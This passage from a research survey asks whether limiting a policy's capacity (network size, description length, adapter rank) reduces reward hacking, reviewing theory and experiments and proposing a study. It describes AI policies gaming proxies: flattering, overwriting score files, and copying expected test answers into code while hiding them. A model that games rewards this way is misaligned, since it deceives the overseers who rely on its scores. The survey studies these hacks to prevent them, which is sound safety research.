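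The bound is of little direct use for neural networks. A small network, or an adapter, with a million 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, for which the bound is about 4,700σ. Many settings produce nearly the same policy, so the effective number of policies is smaller, but estimating it requires a more refined theory.

The assumptions about errors matter even more. The proof needs every policy's error to average zero, though the errors don't have to be independent. A reward model that overrates flattery gives every flattering policy a positive error. If a tenth of all policies flatter, a random class of 32 will include at least one flattering policy 97% of the time, and that policy may well score highest. A smaller class protects against accidental errors that differ from policy to policy, but not against a bias that many policies can exploit.

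The bound also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, although a smaller policy class still helps. If errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for $x$ above 1, the largest of a million errors averages about 1,800, while the largest of 32 averages about 10.

### The cost of processing information

Research on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and computing power, leads to the KL penalty without any mention of faulty rewards. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with an antelope that has to flee from a predator. If it considered every possible path before choosing, the predator would catch it. They ask what resources an agent needs to move from its initial habits to a better decision.

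They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were beforehand, that the cost is higher when they were less probable, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the cost must be a constant times the logarithm of one over the probability. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one costs that constant times log 8, whether the agent does it at once or by halving the options three times.

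An agent that weighs its reward against this cost solves the KL-penalised problem. Its initial habits are the base policy, and beta is the inverse of what Ortega and Braun call a resource parameter. With unlimited resources the agent always picks the best action, and with none it follows its habits.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) interprets the tilt as a random search that stops when resources run out. The agent draws an option from its initial policy and accepts it with a probability that rises with the option's reward. If it rejects the option, it draws again. For the summarising model, this search takes about 6 draws on average at beta = 2 and about 91 at beta = 0.5. A lower beta means more search, which in this example mostly finds flattery.

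The agent can also face a fixed limit instead of a penalty. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) treats an upper limit on the average KL divergence as the agent's capacity to process information. When the limit is near zero, the agent's actions can hardly depend on its situation.

*Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya, 2015) notes that when there are several environments and the initial policy is also optimised, the problem is the same as lossy data compression. The average KL divergence from the initial policy is then the mutual information between the situation and the action. Psychologists call the same trade-off policy compression and use it to explain why people repeat familiar actions in different situations.

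Suppose a help desk receives four equally common kinds of request, each with its own correct reply. Always choosing correctly requires log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information about the request. With half that much information, the best policy still chooses correctly 81% of the time.

A limit on how much information a policy uses about its situation restricts hacks that need careful adjustment to each case, but may favour crude ones. A policy that does the same thing in every situation uses no such information, so the limit does not penalise it. If the proxy overrates flattery for every request, an agent with no capacity at all can still maximise its proxy reward by flattering everyone. Penalising divergence from a fixed, trusted base policy that seldom flatters would discourage the crude hack as well.

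### Description length and simple hacks

The *description length* of a policy is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Limiting it limits the number of policies, since fewer than $2^{20}$ programs have 19 bits or less. A designer can also penalise length instead of setting a limit. If no program is the beginning of another, and the errors are Gaussian as before, then with 99% probability every policy of length $L$ satisfies

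$$\text{error}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,(L\log 2+\log 100)}$$

This comes to 6.1σ for a 20-bit policy and 12.2σ for a 100-bit one. A developer who subtracts this amount from each policy's measured value will choose a complicated policy over a simple one only if it scores much better.

The main objection is that the most dangerous policies may be simple. A program could search through possible plans, predict the proxy reward of each, and carry out the best. It needs only a search procedure, the reward function and a model of the world, and it doesn't have to be longer to find more cunning plans. A policy that behaves decently may need many more bits to encode customs, exceptions and other people's interests. If the search program takes 5,000 bits and the decent policy takes 50,000, a limit of 10,000 bits excludes the decent policy and allows the dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about ideal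 imitators also relies on the fact that a short program can find high reward by searching.

A limit on computation could exclude the reward-maximiser even if a limit on program length doesn't, because a short program can take a very long time to run. The reward-maximiser would have to search every plan, which is impossible in any realistic task. But a policy may need to find only one good hack to do harm, and the protection weakens as computers become faster.

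A second reply is to measure length from a trusted base policy, counting only the bits needed to describe the changes. Decent behaviour that the base policy already has adds nothing to the length. This helps if no change with a short description would produce the bad behaviour. But a language model trained on text about cheating on tests may need only a few bits of change to start cheating.

Another argument for complexity limits is that a learned reward model has millions or billions of parameters, so a policy that exploits its peculiarities might need a long description. That seems right for hacks that depend on many unrelated errors, but it doesn't apply to a hack such as altering the file where the score is stored, which is equally simple however complicated the reward model is.

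The remaining option is to remove dangerous policies, whatever their length. Removing BC made the cleaning robot's proxy unhackable, and blocking access to the score file would work the same way. But the designers have to recognise the danger in advance, and often they can't.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists related questions as open in two research agendas. *Learning Theory* includes the questions of how to build models that favour simplicity without generalising to harmful concepts, and whether measures of a network's complexity during training can predict changes in its honesty. *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers whether accounts of bounded rationality other than limits on computation would predict meaningfully different behaviour from powerful AI systems. If they would, a designer who limits capacity needs to know which account fits the system, because an agent that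 lacks the bits to adapt to each situation may fail differently from one that lacks the time to search.

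## Whether smaller policies hack less in practice

In theory, shrinking the policy class can remove a hack or leave it in place, depending on which policies remain. Experimental results are also mixed. In simulated control tasks, larger networks often hacked more than smaller ones, but larger language models have mostly hacked less than smaller ones, or about as much.

### Larger networks in simulated tasks

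Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the broadest test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulators of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid, then trained networks of many sizes on these proxies. Depending on the environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
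|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No drop |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No drop |
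| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No drop |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Drop |

The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, coincided with a change in behaviour. When the proxy was average speed, the self-driving car merged under small networks and slowed the other traffic slightly, but under networks above a certain size it stopped on the ramp. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning of this change.

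Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. One measure they used was the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the average-speed task, it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

More capacity sometimes helped. In Riverraid, the proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose as well.

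Whether the glucose result counts as hacking depends on whose interests define the true reward. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, extra insulin raises the total cost if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 units. A patient who doesn't pay for insulin might still prefer the larger network's treatment.

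They also varied three things other than network size:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with jerky movement penalised too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered it in that task.
- **Observations.** In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.
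- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

The rounding experiment is the most direct evidence that restricting the policy class can help. Coarse rounding removes policies without changing the network's size. Fine rounding led to lower true reward at a similar proxy reward, so a higher proxy score alone doesn't explain the difference.

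The effect of network size is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues enlarged both the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates future reward, so the larger agents may also have learned from better estimates. Stopping a car on a ramp is also a simple behaviour. Even a network as small as the trusted policy in the average-speed task, which had a single hidden layer of four units, could probably represent it. Small networks may therefore have avoided the hack because training didn't lead them to it, rather than because they lacked the capacity.

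### Larger language models

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, although the team had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

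One explanation they suggest, based on the Bayesian view of the KL penalty, is that a larger model may be a more accurate prior over human answers without putting any more optimisation pressure on the reward model. They acknowledge that two sizes can't establish a trend. The two sizes also differ only by a factor of five. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later cited the result to help justify its choice of policy.

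Larger policies also gain less when compared over a wider range of sizes. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), training against a 32-billion-parameter reward model improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4% on average and a 200-billion-parameter policy by 1.9%. These figures measure performance, so they don't show whether the larger policy hacked less or just had less room to improve.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to comparing policies at the same proxy score. They trained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak grader, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy's reward depended on how many the answer met. Three stronger models then checked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini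 had newly credited and measured what share all three stronger models rejected.

That share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. The policies ended with similar proxy rewards, but the larger ones scored higher when stronger models graded them. The larger policies were therefore better overall, though false credit made up about the same share of their new gains as it did for the smaller policies.

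In other experiments, smaller policies hacked more. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A separate judge model classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers as hacking, 33.2% at 4 billion parameters, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. The judge still rated even the largest model's answers worse than the starting model's in 54.9% of comparisons.

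*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained with DPO and two related methods. At the same penalty strengths, the smallest model moved much further from its base policy and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with one of the methods.

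The smallest model's implied reward also depended more on answer length than the larger models' did. The researchers suggest that a policy relies on simpler features when its capacity is limited, either by a small model or by a tight KL budget. If so, restricting capacity could encourage crude hacks. But a model can rely on length without overoptimising, and the tight budgets that increased this reliance also limited the later decline in quality.

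This comparison changes the proxy as well as the policy. DPO calculates its implied reward from the policy's own probabilities, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models led to lower gold scores even when the policy's size stayed the same.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) states that larger models are more vulnerable to hacking. But after the same training, its two 7-billion-parameter models hacked at rates of 38% and 41% on a coding benchmark, while an 8-billion-parameter model from a newer family hacked at 17%.

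### Why the results disagree

A small policy may hack less because it can't find a hack, or more because it can't raise its proxy score any other way. If hacking scores higher than doing the task better but takes more skill, a small policy may improve honestly while a large one hacks. If doing the task better takes more skill, the small policy is more likely to hack than the large one. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, refusing a question was much easier than understanding an image, which may be why the smallest model hacked most.

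*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Five existing models played text games that contained opportunities to cheat, and the rate of hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. A task that is easy for a large model can be hard for a small one, so small models may more often benefit from hacking. However, the experiment varied game difficulty and didn't train models of different sizes.

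Training can also affect hacking more than what a model is able to represent. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, a single exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other response lost 1, so always giving that phrase was the highest-scoring hack. With the algorithm DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, while with another algorithm, RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68% for all sizes. Even the smallest model could represent the highest-scoring hack, so these differences must come from training.

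Language models of different sizes differ in their base policies as well as their capacity. A 32-billion-parameter model has learned different things in pretraining from a 2-billion-parameter one, and it starts reinforcement learning with different behaviour. The larger model's greater knowledge could reduce hacking even if the number of policies it can represent had no effect.

### Adapter rank

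Developers can vary capacity without changing the base policy by training an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, while the model's original weights stay frozen. In the common method called LoRA, as *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) sets out, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W=BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

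The number $r$ limits the *rank* of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which the change can alter the layer's output. An unrestricted change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while a rank-1 change has 8,192. A rank-8 adapter can make every change that a rank-1 adapter can, so raising the rank adds policies to the class without removing any.

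We found no experiment that measures reward hacking while varying adapter rank or the number of trained parameters, though one may exist. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) comes closest. It found no consistent difference between ranks of 8, 16 and 32 in an undesired behaviour that models learned under reinforcement learning.

Other studies measure how well adapters learn. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports average rewards between 0.824 and 0.844 on school mathematics for ranks from 8 to 128. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) covers a wider range, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder mathematics:

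| Adapter rank | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

The rank-128 adapter could represent everything the rank-1 adapter learned, so its collapse was a failure of training. Larger batches didn't prevent the collapse. Anyone who tested hacking at ranks 1 and 128 with these settings could easily mistake unstable training for an effect of capacity. The sweep used one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

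### Why low rank need not mean simple behaviour

A rank-1 change to a layer has the form $\Delta W=ba^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers. For an input $x$, it changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W x=b\,(a^\top x)$$

The adapter measures how strongly the input matches the pattern $a$ and adds that multiple of $b$. The operation is simple, but its effect depends on the rest of the model. Suppose $a$ matches prompts that show the tests a program must pass, and adding $b$ makes the model more likely to copy the expected answers into its code. If the change adds 5 to the log-odds of copying, the probability of copying on those prompts rises from 0.1% to about 13%. The model still has to read the tests, write working code and hide the copied answers, but it learned to do these things in pretraining.

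A low-rank adapter can also hold a lot of information. The rank-1 adapter in *Structure Over Scale* has 2.7 million parameters, or about 43 million bits at 16 bits each. That is ample room for a detailed hack.

Some evidence suggests that hacking affects the dominant part of an update. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main directions in which weights changed during clean training and during training that led to hacking. Both the top direction and the top five were less consistent over time in the hacking run. This gives developers little reason to expect a low-rank adapter to prevent the hack, though it doesn't prove that one could reproduce it.

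### An experiment that would isolate capacity

A good experiment would compare the true rewards of policies from different classes at the same KL divergence and proxy score. Adapters make this practical:

1. Start every run from the same base model, with the same prompts and proxy reward. Train adapters of ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 in the same layers.
2. Use a task with an exact true reward, and plant two hacks in the proxy. One should work the same way on every prompt, like a stock phrase, while the other should require a different response to each prompt.
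3. Before the experiment, check on a reward without hacks that training is stable at every rank. Use the same settings for all ranks if possible, and several random seeds.
4. Run each rank at several penalty strengths. Save checkpoints often, and record the proxy score, the true reward and the total KL from the base policy.
5. Compare true rewards only between checkpoints with nearly equal KL and proxy scores.

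If runs with different ranks are compared after the same number of steps, a difference in hacking may only reflect a difference in training speed. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when detectable hacking will begin, reports that the onset shifts with settings such as the learning rate and the number of sampled answers. A change in rank could likewise shift the onset by making training faster or slower, even if it had no other effect.

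Small differences take a lot of data to detect. If the true reward is a success rate near 50%, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 4,400 answers from each of two ranks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Variation between seeds would raise that number.

Suppose that at a KL of 8 nats and a proxy score of 5, the rank-1 policies have an average true reward of 3.5 and the rank-64 policies 2.5. The smaller class would then have given protection beyond what comes from limiting the KL or the proxy score. If both averages were 3, a low rank might still help by keeping the policy from reaching higher proxy scores, but a developer could get the same benefit by stopping training earlier.

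If the low-rank policies do hack less, the researchers could test why by training the rank-1 adapter directly on the rank-64 policy's hacking answers. If the adapter learned to reproduce the hack on new prompts, that would show that the smaller policy class can represent the hack, and a better training method might find it.
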